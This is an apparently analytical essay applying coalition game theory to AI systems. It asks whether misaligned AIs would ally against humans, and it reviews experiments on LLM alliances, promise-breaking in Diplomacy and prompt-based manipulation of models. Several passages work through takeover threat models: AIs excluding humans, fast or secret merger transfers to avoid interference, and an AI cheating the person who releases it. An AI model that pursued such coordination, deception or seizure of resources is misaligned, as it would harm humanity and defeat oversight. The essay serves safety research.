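The proofs also show why an excluded party needs something its rivals can't take. When wealth is the only source of power, an agent with no wealth can't help one of the other two overpower the other, and an even split between those two is in the core. If the excluded agent has any fixed strength, it could provide that help, and the split is no longer in the core. An AI that wants to bargain with its rivals' partners therefore has to do so before it loses its resources, unless it has a skill it would keep.

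A party has a stronger defence if every winning coalition needs it. In *The Core*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give an example in which four parties divide \$100 million. If the rules are changed to require an 80% majority, every winning coalition must include the same two parties and at least one of the other two. Any division of the whole sum between the two indispensable parties is then in the core.

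The winners need one of the other two, but both get nothing because either can replace the other. A higher threshold for taking action would therefore protect an AI only if the others couldn't find a substitute for it. For instance, A and B would gain much less by seizing C's factories if they couldn't run them without C.

### How large should the winning coalition be?

The political scientist William Riker argued that winners have a reason to keep their coalition small. His size principle applies to zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, and assumes that players are rational, know everything relevant and can pay one another. He claimed that under these conditions only minimal winning coalitions form, meaning coalitions that would lose if any member left.

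A coalition may shut out a rival because every extra member claims a share of the winnings. Suppose five AIs each hold a fifth of the resources, and any three can take everything from the other two without losses. Three winners would each have a third of the resources, but four would each have only a quarter, so once three have agreed, they have no reason to admit a fourth.

Real parties may not know how many allies they need. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* quotes Riker as saying that, in less idealised situations, participants form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". If three of the five AIs had only a 60% chance of winning and would lose everything if they failed, each would expect 0.2, no more than it already has. With four members and a 95% chance, each would expect about 0.24. Uncertainty about strength can therefore bring a fourth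 AI into the coalition, but it leaves the fifth worse off.

*A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions* disputes Riker's derivation. It presents counter-examples, concludes that the principle is unsound in general, and derives a weaker result, an upper limit on how many players can gain in such games. The winning coalition can still be larger than the minimum, because some members may not gain. For example, an AI might join an attack only to avoid becoming a target.

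*The Development of Positive Political Theory* (Damiani, 2026) describes a critique by Robert Butterworth, a response by Kenneth Shepsle, and a later formal proof by Richard McKelvey, which remained largely unpublished. Damiani considers Riker's intuitions about coalitions powerful but thinks mathematical and game-theoretical limitations affected the analysis.

The zero-sum condition also limits how well the principle applies to mergers. Seizing existing resources is roughly zero-sum, unless a war destroys some of them. Pooling that creates savings is not zero-sum, so A and B can do better by including C if that saves enough of the resources used for guarding, as in the version of the three-AI example with a 6% saving.

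### Fear of being next

A minimal coalition may be dangerous for its own members, because after two AIs have removed a third, the stronger of the two may remove the weaker. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008), models this risk in ruling coalitions. The players in the model can't make binding promises. A group with more than half of the current coalition's power can remove everyone else, and those who remain share the resources in proportion to their power.

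A coalition is self-enforcing if no group inside it can remove the others and then be safe itself. Take three AIs called D, E and F, with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could remove the third, since even D and E have 7 against F's 5. But no pair forms:

- If D and E removed F, E would remove D.
- If D and F removed E, F would remove D.
- If E and F removed D, F would remove E.

All three AIs stay because the weaker member of each possible pair refuses to help remove the third. D, for example, keeps 3/12 of the resources, but would end up with nothing after helping to remove E or F. The third AI is safe because the other two can't trust each other without it, whereas Riker's principle would predict a coalition of two.

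Now add a fourth AI, G, with a power of 10. G is weaker than the other three combined (12) but stronger than any two of them (at most 9). If two of them joined G to remove the third, G could then remove them both. A single AI that joined G would be in the same danger. So all three refuse G's offers. D, E and F can safely remove G, because none of them can remove another afterwards without forming one of the unsafe pairs. Removing G raises D's share from 3/22, about 14%, to 25%.

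Strength can therefore make a party a target. If G had a power of 13, it could remove the other three by itself. With a power of 10, it can't rule alone, and none of the others will risk partnering with it because it is too strong.

G would also be shut out if it were somewhat weaker. With a power of 8, G would be a safe partner for E and F, whose combined power of 9 would let them resist it. But E's share would be only 4/17 (about 24%) in a coalition with F and G, compared with 4/12 (about 33%) in one with D and F. E and F would both rather keep D, because D's lower power entitles it to less. This result resembles Riker's principle, since the coalition that forms is the least powerful one that can both win and survive.

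Whether a party is safe can also depend on how many others there are. Suppose a group of AIs have nearly equal powers, with no exact ties. Three are safe together, as D, E and F are. In a group of four, three can remove the fourth and be safe afterwards. The same can happen in a group of five or six, because the three strongest hold more than half the power. But among seven, no three have a majority, and any group of four, five or six that removed the rest would then remove some of its own members. All seven therefore stay, and the next safe size is fifteen.

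These results assume that each AI's power stays fixed and that removal involves no losses. If AIs took over the factories of those they removed, they would grow stronger with each victory, and a coalition that had been safe might no longer be safe. Losses from fighting could have the opposite effect by making a second removal not worthwhile.

### Would binding mergers make exclusion easier?

D refuses to join E against F because it expects E to betray it. A merger that both could verify would solve this problem, because a single successor would hold their combined resources and pursue agreed goals, leaving no stronger partner to remove the weaker one.

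Suppose D and E merge, remove F, and divide all the resources in proportion to their original powers. D then has 3/7 (about 43%) and E has 4/7 (about 57%), compared with 25% and 33% without binding agreements. F drops from about 42% to nothing. If every coalition used proportional shares, D and E would also prefer each other to F as partners, because F would claim a larger share. Binding mergers therefore make exclusion easier in this example, and the strongest AI is the one excluded.

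If the parties can negotiate their shares, any of the three might be left out. F can offer D 45% and keep 55%, which is better for both than D's merger with E. E can then make D or F another offer. This is the majority game again, with an empty core, until two of them merge. After that, the excluded AI can't tempt either of them away, because neither exists as a separate party with resources to withdraw. The merger also removes the members' fear of each other, so the outsider can't exploit it.

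G gains the most from being able to make a binding promise, because without one it can't find a partner and the other three remove it. It needs only one of them as a partner. It could guarantee D 40% of the resources, well above the 25% D would get by helping to remove G. G and D together have a power of 13, against 9 for E and F. G is then no longer the obvious target, but the outcome is still uncertain, because E and F could offer D more and G could turn to E or F instead.

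D and E would have to merge before attacking F, because a merger becomes binding only as the parties hand over their resources. If they attacked first and planned to merge afterwards, E could betray D as soon as F was gone.

Suppose they transfer equal fractions of their holdings to a successor that defends the agreement. After a fraction $f$ has moved, E still controls $4(1 - f)$. D and the successor together control

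$$3(1 - f) + 7f = 3 + 4f.$$

E can no longer win by itself once $f$ is above 1/8. But F, with a power of 5, could offer to help E break the agreement, and together they would be stronger than D and the successor until $f$ reaches 3/4. F could make a similar offer to D until $f$ reaches 2/3. F could therefore break up the merger during most of the handover, if it can detect the transfer and make a promise that D or E believes. A fast or secret transfer would prevent this.

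D and E could get the same effect without a joint objective. If they could sign an enforceable treaty to divide F's resources, D would be just as safe from E, and both could keep their own goals. The ability to commit makes exclusion easier, and a merger is one way to get it.

Commitment can also prevent exclusion if all three parties use it early enough. Suppose three equally strong AIs have no goals in common, any two would certainly defeat the third, and the war would destroy a tenth of the resources. The two winners would each get 0.45 of the original total. An AI that thinks every pair is equally likely to form has a two-thirds chance of being a winner, so it expects 0.3. A binding deal that gave each a third would be better for all three. They would have to sign it before any two reached an agreement, because those two would then expect 0.45 each and would reject a third. A and B are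 unlikely to sign such a deal with C, because their joint product makes it clear from the start which pair will form.

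## Would AI systems with different goals side against humans?

Humans could end up in C's position, holding resources that other parties would like to divide between themselves. Misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, would probably also have different goals from one another. Some people therefore hope to play them off against each other, for example by having one AI supervise another. A supervisor with no loyalty to the AI it watches might side with humans about half the time, and more often if humans arranged the rewards well.

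Others expect the AIs to side with each other. Nobody has seen AIs strong enough to overpower humanity make this choice, so the debate relies on theory and historical comparisons.

### The case for an alliance against humans

An essay on LessWrong gives two familiar arguments that AIs with different goals would side against humans, and a third that its author considers common sense. One familiar argument is that better reasoners think more alike, so very capable AIs might predict one another's decisions and cooperate without contact, as Oesterheld suggested distant civilisations could. Humans would be left out because they don't reason the same way, even if none of the AIs wished them harm.

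The AIs could also promise to build a joint successor once humans were out of the way. Humans couldn't take part, because in this scenario they don't know how to specify their own goals or check what an AI is pursuing. An AI could teach them, but it would then have to share the resources with one more party.

The common-sense argument starts from the observation that powerful parties negotiate with each other more often, and more efficiently, than with weak ones. It doesn't require perfect prediction or a merger. The essay imagines a tribe visited by two industrial nations that are old enemies. A member of the tribe offers to lead one nation's forces into a trap in return for the other's protection.

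The second nation is tempted by the tribe's offer, but before it next meets the tribe, it meets its enemy many times to discuss territory and trade. It uses the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip, and the enemy learns of the plan and makes a better offer. The tribe isn't there to respond. The two nations agree to exploit the tribe together, even though they still hate each other.

One reader of Dai's post on AI coordination used colonialism to challenge Hanson's hope that humans could rely on the laws AIs use among themselves. European powers fought each other constantly, the reader pointed out, yet divided much of Africa, Asia and South America between them more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected treaties and the European balance of power to protect the tribe would have been disastrously wrong. The reader thought AIs might even go to war with each other and still leave humans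 out of any deal they reached, as European powers often did with their local allies.

### What does colonial history show?

A critic of the tribe story replied that industrial powers did fight each other, with local peoples on different sides, and that colonisation was mainly a race between competitors who seldom cooperated. The critic thought that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot partly because of which colonists each people chose as allies. The essay's author asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides. The critic claimed only that their fates varied greatly.

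The history is weak evidence about AIs, but it suggests that strong parties don't have to merge, or even make peace, to take what a weaker party owns. It also suggests that the weaker party's choice of allies can affect how much it loses.

The same critic doubted that every AI would be completely misaligned. AIs that partly shared human goals might form a coalition around humanity, and the others might then join forces against it. The critic compared the second group to Germany and Japan in the Second World War, which allied out of necessity and would probably have fought each other if they had won. Humans might be on both sides, since a rogue AI would have reason to look for human allies.

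*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a conflict between mixed coalitions. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-1, combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into an interdependent system so that neither can betray the other. Deep-1 has great influence in China, and several other countries use Agent-4. The two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they negotiate with Elara-3, an American AI that shares its developers' goals.

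Under the deal, Elara-3 keeps Earth and a quarter of space for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 gets the remaining quarter. The three AIs design a fourth AI to enforce these terms. The result is a partition, since each AI keeps its own goals.

Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but it accepts a quarter because it is risk-averse and wants to avoid deaths. Suppose its utility is the square root of its share and it has a 90% chance of winning. A quarter then has a utility of 0.5, while a war without deaths would have an expected utility of 0.9. Elara-3 should prefer the quarter only if the deaths would reduce the utility of victory by more than 44%. An AI that is unlikely to win a war can therefore still get a large share by threatening to cause enough harm.

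Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project commented that the scenario's events seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic. He said he hadn't previously thought carefully about how two misaligned AIs might cooperate in these circumstances. The scenario's author was unsure whether having more AI developers would help, because it would raise the chance of at least one aligned AI but also of at least one misaligned AI.

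### Would a better decision theory make AIs generous?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an AI with a sophisticated decision theory would cooperate only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. He thinks people misunderstand the theory when they hope such an AI would leave humans a few stars because it cooperates in situations where simpler agents defect. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, such an AI would normally defect, because the rock's move doesn't depend on what the AI does.

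Soares imagines a person who can release a paperclip AI from a secure computer. The AI offers half the universe in return for its freedom. The person can't tell whether it will keep its word, guesses there's a 50% chance, and decides that an expected quarter of the universe is better than waiting for a worse AI to appear. But the person would make the same guess about an AI that planned to break its promise, and would release it too, so the AI gets twice as many paperclips by cheating.

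A small calculation shows how well humans would need to judge the AI. Let $r$ be the chance that they release it if it would keep its promise, and $r'$ the chance that they release it if it wouldn't. If the promise is to give humans a share $s$ of everything, honesty pays only when

$$r(1-s) > r'.$$

To get half the universe, humans must be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as one that would cheat. To get 1%, they only need to be slightly more than 1% less likely to release the one that would cheat.

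This seems to help humans who ask for very little, such as Soares's example of one star system, which he treats as about $10^{-24}$ of the reachable universe. He still expects the AI to refuse, because a superintelligence could study the people who released it and become almost certain that they had looked in the wrong place for signs of cheating. He presents this as his best guess, and it is harder to defend than his main point that an AI has no reason to reward a decision that didn't depend on its honesty.

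Soares sees other obstacles too. The AI would have a stronger incentive to fool humans than to be honest with them. If a rival developer was close behind, its AI might ask for less than humans did in return for cooperating. Humans would also have to specify exactly what they wanted done with their share. Soares suspects that people who could solve these problems could build an AI that shared their goals, so they wouldn't need to bargain with one that didn't.

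### Would AIs gain more from trade and law?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett is more optimistic. He distinguishes an AI that helps people because it shares their values from one that helps because they pay it. A paperclip AI could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. A more capable AI could earn more, and humans could live on their capital and government benefits.

Barnett gives several reasons why AIs might not simply seize that capital:

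- An attempted takeover could fail, and every extra ally would make discovery more likely.
- War is usually less efficient than trade.
- AIs would need stable laws to make long-term plans, and robbing humans would weaken those laws.
- Newer AIs would eventually make today's AIs obsolete, so today's AIs would not want to set a precedent for robbing the obsolete.

One objection is that AIs that could jointly overpower humanity would have little reason to trade with it, because they could divide its wealth among themselves. A reply is that no natural coalition includes every AI and excludes every human, and future conflicts could just as easily have AIs and humans on both sides.

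Barnett's point about precedent relies on the same reasoning as the earlier case, in which D, E and F refused to remove one another because each feared being next. But that fear protects a weak party only when the others can't make binding promises to each other. If AIs could guarantee one another's property while leaving human property out of the agreement, they could rob humans without making each other less secure. His argument is strongest if AIs depend on the same courts and contracts as humans.

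The game-theoretic essay *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* draws on evolutionary biology to argue that misaligned AI is more likely to cooperate with or avoid humans than to subjugate or eradicate them. It looks at how groups of mutually powerful agents tend to settle, so its conclusion is less reassuring if humans lose most of their power.

At first, humans could withhold the electricity, chips and labour that AIs need, but they would lose this leverage as AIs learned to supply these themselves. An AI that expected to grow stronger might keep a deal only until it could safely break it. A supporter of the trade argument made an exception for an agent vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including other AIs. A coalition might become that powerful even if no member could alone.

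### Would the AIs fight each other first?

Another view is that AIs with different goals would be enemies before they could form an alliance. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a paperclip AI and a pencil AI can't both fill the universe with their own product. Even an updated paperclip AI with a slightly different goal could be a threat to the old version.

In the post's simple model, an AI must defeat humanity and then compete with all the other AIs, with each AI equally likely to win. Its overall chance of success is therefore its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs. If its chance of defeating humanity doubles each year while the number of AIs grows by half, waiting a year raises its overall chance by a third. If the growth rates are reversed, waiting lowers it by a quarter, so the AI should attack immediately, even if it has only a 1% chance of defeating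 humanity. The post predicts that the number of AIs will grow faster, which would lead to many failed attacks that alert humans to the danger.

If the AIs shared knowledge and waited together, they would be much more dangerous. The author doubts that such alliances would last, and illustrates why with a game between two AIs. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning. If only one attacks, it has a 51% chance and the other has a 10% chance. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Each AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

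But attacking a partner that waits adds only one percentage point to an AI's chance of winning, so even a small penalty for attacking would make it better for both to wait. A binding merger would also solve the problem. One reader suggested a value handshake, and another replied that two human superpowers can't sign a contract that guarantees world peace. Whether the AIs would fight first therefore depends partly on whether they could verify each other's promises better than countries can.

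AIs don't need similar goals to gain from robbing humans. The paperclip and pencil AIs could seize the metal humans own and divide it, even if neither valued the other's product. Shared goals would make their alliance stronger, as they did for A and B. If developers train AIs in similar ways, the AIs may have more in common with each other than with humans. One proposal is to vary the training so that successive generations start with different goals. That might reduce the gains from a merger, but each generation could still gain by dividing human resources with the next.

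### How much would humans have to offer?

Humans could try to outbid the alliance. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, humans have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying.

A smaller offer is enough if extra resources are worth less and less to the AI. Suppose its utility is the square root of its share, so that the whole universe is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. A takeover attempt then has an expected utility of 0.5, and a certain payment of $x$ is better if

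$$\sqrt{x} > 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x > 0.25.$$

This AI would accept slightly more than a quarter. If it thinks humans will pay with probability $q$, the payment $x$ has to satisfy $q\sqrt{x} > 0.5$.

*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends trying to train AIs to be much more risk-averse than this. In its main example, an AI with $w$ dollars has a utility of $1-e^{-0.01w}$, which can never exceed 1, so a few hundred dollars is worth almost as much to the AI as the universe. The table shows roughly the lowest offer that would stop each kind of AI from attempting a takeover with a 50% chance of success, assuming the AI would have nothing if it failed.

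| Chance that humans pay | Linear utility | Square-root utility | The paper's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% of the universe | 25% | $69 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 39% | $98 |
| 60% | 83% | 69% | $179 |
| 51% | 98% | 96% | $394 |

By the paper's calculation, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts future income by 10% a year. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable. But no payment would satisfy any of these AIs if they thought a takeover was more likely to succeed than humans were to pay.

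Developers may not be able to produce this kind of risk aversion, because they can train an AI on small gambles but can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world. However, the paper reports that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with enormous stakes.

### What if humans have to pay several AIs?

If copies of an AI care as much about each other's income as their own, one wage could satisfy them all, but if each cares only about its own income, every copy needs a wage. As a precaution, *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every copy. At 10 cents a day each, a million copies would receive $100,000 a day in total.

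The share humans must offer can rise much faster if the AIs have linear utility. Suppose two such AIs can attack only together, with a 50% chance of winning the whole universe, and can divide the winnings however they like. The attack is worth half the universe to the pair, so humans must offer them at least that much in total. Giving one AI 30% and the other nothing wouldn't prevent the attack, because the second could promise the first 70% of the winnings, which would be worth 35% after allowing for the risk of failure.

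Now suppose there are more AIs and any two of them could attack with the same 50% chance. Humans must then give every pair at least half the universe, which is a quarter per AI if the shares are equal. Three AIs would need 75% in total, four would need everything, and five would need more than there is. With square-root utility, each AI would need an eighth, so eight AIs would need everything. Bribery therefore gets harder when many AIs can replace each other in an attack, even if each is weak alone.

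Shared goals can also increase how much humans must give AIs to prevent an attack. Suppose the two AIs that can attack only together are A and B, whose joint product is worth 0.8 per unit to each of them. A successful attack would be worth 0.8 to each, so each expects 0.4 from trying. If they had to use their shares separately to make their own products, humans would have to give each 40% of the universe, or 80% in total. If they could pool their shares to make the joint product, half the universe between them would be enough. Letting AIs cooperate peacefully could therefore reduce what humans have to give them.

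Training AIs to be risk-averse would let humans pay them less, but it could also make them more willing to share a victory if they can form large alliances. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of taking over alone, or a 90% chance if it joins nine others and accepts a tenth of the universe. With linear utility, joining lowers its expected share from 30% to 9%, so it should refuse. The risk-averse AI in the paper's example values a tenth of the universe almost as much as all of it, so it should join. To keep it out of the alliance, humans would have to convince it that they were more than 90% likely to pay.

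### Whose promises would an AI believe?

*Risk-Averse AIs* considers the possibility that other people or misaligned AIs will try to outbid an AI's human employers. The AI in its example will reject a rival's offer, even of the whole universe, if it thinks the rival has at most a 50% chance of keeping its promise and its employers have a 51% chance of paying it $394. The paper predicts that AIs will probably trust their employers more than outsiders, because the employers could build a record of paying and any approach from an outsider might be a test.

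Those who expect AIs to unite would dispute this. If AIs can inspect one another's code but humans can't prove what they intend, an AI might find a rival AI's promise more believable than a human's. Humans also control almost everything an AI sees, so an AI may struggle to tell a real offer from a fake one. The paper adds that developers and users will probably make many fake offers, and that society may change radically before a delayed payment is due.

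Its suggestions include paying AIs during training and deployment, and keeping some communication channels free of false offers. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. Governments could go further and give AIs the right to own property and sign contracts, which would create part of the world Barnett describes. These measures could persuade an AI that humans intend to pay, but it would also have to believe that humans will still have the power to do so.

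Regular wages avoid part of the problem Soares described. A person who releases an AI in return for half the universe gives up control before finding out whether it will keep its promise. An employer can pay for one day's work at a time and stop if the AI misbehaves. The AI then has a reason to cooperate even if nobody can read its goals. This holds as long as the employer can still cut off its wages and the AI thinks the next payment is more likely to arrive than a takeover is to succeed.

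## What have experiments with AI systems found?

No published experiment appears to have tested a binding merger of two AI systems' utility functions. Researchers have studied simpler questions, such as whether AI systems form alliances, whether they keep promises to their allies, and how they choose partners. Most of the systems they tested were weak by current standards, and hardly any had goals that lasted beyond the experiment.

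### Alliances between simple learners

The best evidence on enforceable deals predates the era of chatbots. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) tested whether systems trained by reinforcement learning would form alliances in games where one player's gain is always a loss to the others. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned it a reward.

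In a three-player game, two players can often do better by working together against the third, but each may be tempted to betray the other or fear being betrayed. Researchers have called this an alliance dilemma. They generated 1,000 random games with three players and two possible actions, and checked what happened when one player stuck to a fixed strategy. In 54% of the games, at least one such strategy put the other two players in an alliance dilemma.

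In one game, three players each pick heads or tails. Anyone who picks differently from the other two loses, and the others share the prize. If the third player always picks heads, the other two can both pick tails and get half the prize each. But a player who picks tails alone gets nothing, and picking heads never wins a smaller share than picking tails. Two learners in this position both ended up picking heads, so each player got a third of the prize.

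The two learners did worse when the rules rewarded the odd one out. They could have averaged three-eighths of the prize each by sometimes copying the third player. Instead, both learned never to copy it, so the third player was always the odd one out and won the whole prize every time.

### What binding contracts changed

The same researchers then built a longer game in which three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or throws it away. The player with the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it. Two players who give each other all their chips finish with five each and split the prize. But a player who accepts a chip and gives nothing back can win outright.

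Three ordinary learners soon threw away all their chips, and each got a third of the prize. The problem was a lack of reliable partners. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's gifts, the learner it copied learned to give, and the pair shared the prize.

The researchers then let players propose contracts, each naming a partner, the move the player wanted from that partner and the move it promised in return. If two players proposed the same contract, the game forced both to carry it out. When only two of the three learners could sign contracts, they consistently shared the prize and the third got nothing. When all three could sign, they competed for a place in the winning pair, and their rewards fluctuated throughout training.

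This supports the earlier argument that binding promises make exclusion easier. The third learner got a third of the prize when nobody could make a deal, but got nothing once the other two could make one.

A weaker kind of enforcement also worked. Players had six time steps to keep a promise and lost 1 point if they didn't. Early in training, players move at random and usually break their contracts, so they would have learned to avoid contracts altogether. To prevent this, the researchers made them propose some contracts during training. The players first learned to agree to throw chips away, and only later to exchange them. They exchanged fewer chips than when they were forced to keep their contracts. Hughes and colleagues thought this was probably because players still broke some promises.

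These contracts covered only single moves, so each player kept its own goal and nobody had to agree on how to weight the goals. The game also enforced every deal perfectly, or detected every broken one. Two AIs considering a merger would have to arrange enforcement or detection themselves.

### Promises that nothing enforces

Language models can negotiate in words, and researchers often test them with the board game Diplomacy. Seven powers compete for territory, and players talk to each other before giving orders to their armies and fleets, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Cicero and Diplodocus, two specialised systems that Meta AI introduced in 2022. Cicero negotiated in ordinary language, while Diplodocus played a version without messages, in which players signal their intentions through their moves.

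General-purpose language models can now play the full game too. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that even smaller models could finish a game, and that larger ones played better. But the models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They were more likely to keep promises to defend or stay neutral.

The study suggests that the models may understand how much a promise limits their strategy, since they kept the promises that restricted them least. But a player can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas supporting an attack requires the right order at the right time. Some of the broken promises may therefore have been mistakes or changes of plan, though an ally that depends on the support goes without it either way.

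The models could also manipulate another model. In a separate test, attempts to override its instructions worked 31% of the time, and lies worked 11% of the time. The only target was Mistral-Small, so the rates may be very different for other models.

Diplomacy also shows how an outsider might discover an alliance. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025) describes a method that extracts agreements from conversations between pairs of players and uses them to work out who is allied with whom. In the earlier example where D and E tried to merge before attacking F, this method could have warned F in time to make one of them a better offer, if F could read their messages.

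Results also depend on how much conflict is built into the game. In a variant of Diplomacy mentioned in the same paper, all players can gain together, and language-model agents achieved high combined payoffs. Broken promises in ordinary Diplomacy therefore don't show that the same models would betray partners when cooperation offered more.

### Goals that come from a prompt

In another kind of experiment, language models play parties that must agree on a deal, with goals set by prompts. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated an earlier study of such a game, in which the prompts can also make a party greedy or tell it to sabotage the talks.

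When the researchers made a party called the Environmental League greedy, two of the models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, reached more deals that included five or six parties. This was surprising, because a greedy party might be expected to make broad agreement harder. The researchers suggest that the other parties may have made concessions earlier. If so, a stubborn party can get better terms without driving the others away, as in the earlier example where one AI committed to a demand and its flexible rival gave in. But the result comes from one party in one game, and the explanation is a guess.

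The study also concluded that stronger models follow such prompts better. This makes the experiments easier to run but limits what they show about AIs with lasting goals. A model instructed to play a greedy environmental group loses nothing of its own if the talks fail, and the next prompt can make it play the developer.

In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) considers a more serious version of this problem, in which an agent's preference between two outcomes may reverse when the prompt changes. Guo proves that a standard auction method for getting honest bids can then fail. Such an agent would also be a poor candidate for a merger, because it would have no settled utility function to put into the joint objective.

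### Choosing partners by skill

In the largest experiment on how language models form groups, the models chose their own partners. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The researchers had measured each agent's skill at mathematics, factual questions and logic. They ran 2,400 episodes, 400 under each of six conditions. In each episode, the agents formed groups to answer a question. One agent could change groups each round, and the episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds.

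At the end of an episode, the researchers asked each agent three times whether it would prefer each of the other groups, or working alone, to its current group, and took the majority answer. They counted the grouping as stable if no agent preferred to move.

The researchers' own prompting method, Coalition-of-Thought, told each agent to list the members' skills and look for gaps and overlaps. It then had to estimate how well each group would perform and how much effort coordination would take before stating its preference.

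| How the agents were grouped or prompted | Stable groupings | Consistency of preferences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | Not reported | 58% |
| Each agent joins the group with the best immediate payoff | 52.1% | 71% | 69% |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 79% | 77% |
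| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

With the new method, agents that all ran on Claude 3 formed stable groups 81% of the time. The mixed set did so 73% of the time but answered more questions correctly. Stability fell from 82% with four agents to 57% with ten.

Guo and colleagues argue that groups last when their members' preferences are consistent, even if those preferences are mistaken. However, across the conditions they compared, the consistency of agents' preferences was almost perfectly correlated with their ability to recognise which group was more valuable, so the data can't show whether groups lasted because of consistency or accuracy.

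The agents' choices also didn't match the formula for what they were supposed to want. The formula scores a group by its best member in each skill, subtracts a penalty for coordination and divides the result equally among the members. The first GPT-4 agent gets about 0.57 by working alone, and even the weakest agent gets about 0.51, but no pair of the six agents can give its members more than about 0.2 each. Every agent should therefore have worked alone, yet the average group had 2.1 members. The stability rates may show how settled the agents' stated preferences were, but they don't show that the agents had found the groups that served them best.

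The test for stability also fits mergers poorly, because it lets an agent join a group without the group's consent. The preprint gives an example in which a strong agent gets 0.85 alone, a weak one gets 0.25 alone, and each gets about 0.32 if they join. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving, so no arrangement is stable. In a merger, the strong agent would refuse, and they would stay apart. The test also does not cover several agents leaving together, which is how A and B left the pool with C.

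Guo's thesis reports the same 73.2% and 58.4% but attributes them to tests with four, eight and sixteen agents, whereas the preprint used six. Guo is also the preprint's first author, so the thesis isn't independent confirmation. All the models tested in the preprint date from 2024, and newer ones might behave differently.

### How many skills are worth pooling?

The agents in that experiment had different abilities but the same values. So do the agents in Eslami (2026). *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* examines how a central program should choose agents for a task. The program adds agents one at a time, as long as the next one contributes more than it costs to run.

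Eslami tested this in a simulation with eight artificial agents and 500 tasks, but no real language models. The program used about two agents per task and achieved 99.5% of the best possible result. Using all eight agents achieved only 38.8%, because the extra agents mostly duplicated work. The program's result fell to as little as 66% of the best possible when its estimates were noisy or the agents' skills didn't have diminishing returns.

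The paper assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each agent adds less when more of the others are already present. Under this assumption, it proves that an agent's Shapley value (its average contribution across all joining orders) lies between what it would add by joining last and what it would add by joining first. The paper doesn't claim that the agents would want to stay together. A well-known theorem places the Shapley value in the core, the set of deals that no subgroup could improve on by leaving, when agents add more to larger groups. Eslami assumes the opposite and leaves open whether the core contains any deal.

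A simple example suggests that teams of agents with overlapping skills usually don't produce enough to keep every member. Suppose two such agents can each produce 0.6 alone and 0.8 together. Each would need at least 0.6 to stay, but they have only 0.8 to share. The same problem arises with any number of agents under diminishing returns, unless their contributions add up exactly. A central program can still put them in one team, but agents that were free to leave would leave. A and B don't have this problem, because their joint product makes them more valuable together than apart.

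### Factions that form around a label

Alliances may also form for reasons unrelated to skills or goals. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 9 to 25 language-model agents a shared goal and varied what the agents knew about each other. The agents came from up to five model families, such as Qwen and Gemma.

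In one game, the group had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, the agents voted to remove one another until only a few were left. In every round, each agent voted and sent messages to two others. The group succeeded or failed together, so an agent gained nothing by favouring its own family or by surviving.

When the researchers told the agents which family each belonged to, the agents tended to agree with members of their own family. The table shows how closely the groups that formed matched the families, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means a perfect match. Each figure is an average over 50 runs, and the ranges cover groups of different sizes and compositions.

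| What the agents saw | Electing a leader | Removing players |
|---|---|---|
| No family labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

The shuffled labels are the most informative because they assigned agents to families they didn't belong to. The agents still sided with those who had the same label, so similar models thinking alike can't be the only cause of the factions. Factions also formed when colours replaced the family names.

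The labels made the groups less effective. On average, labelled groups took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. In the removal game with nine agents, removing a player took six votes, and a family of three had only three. Agents that voted with their own family still needed votes from outside it, which may help explain why labelled groups failed more often.

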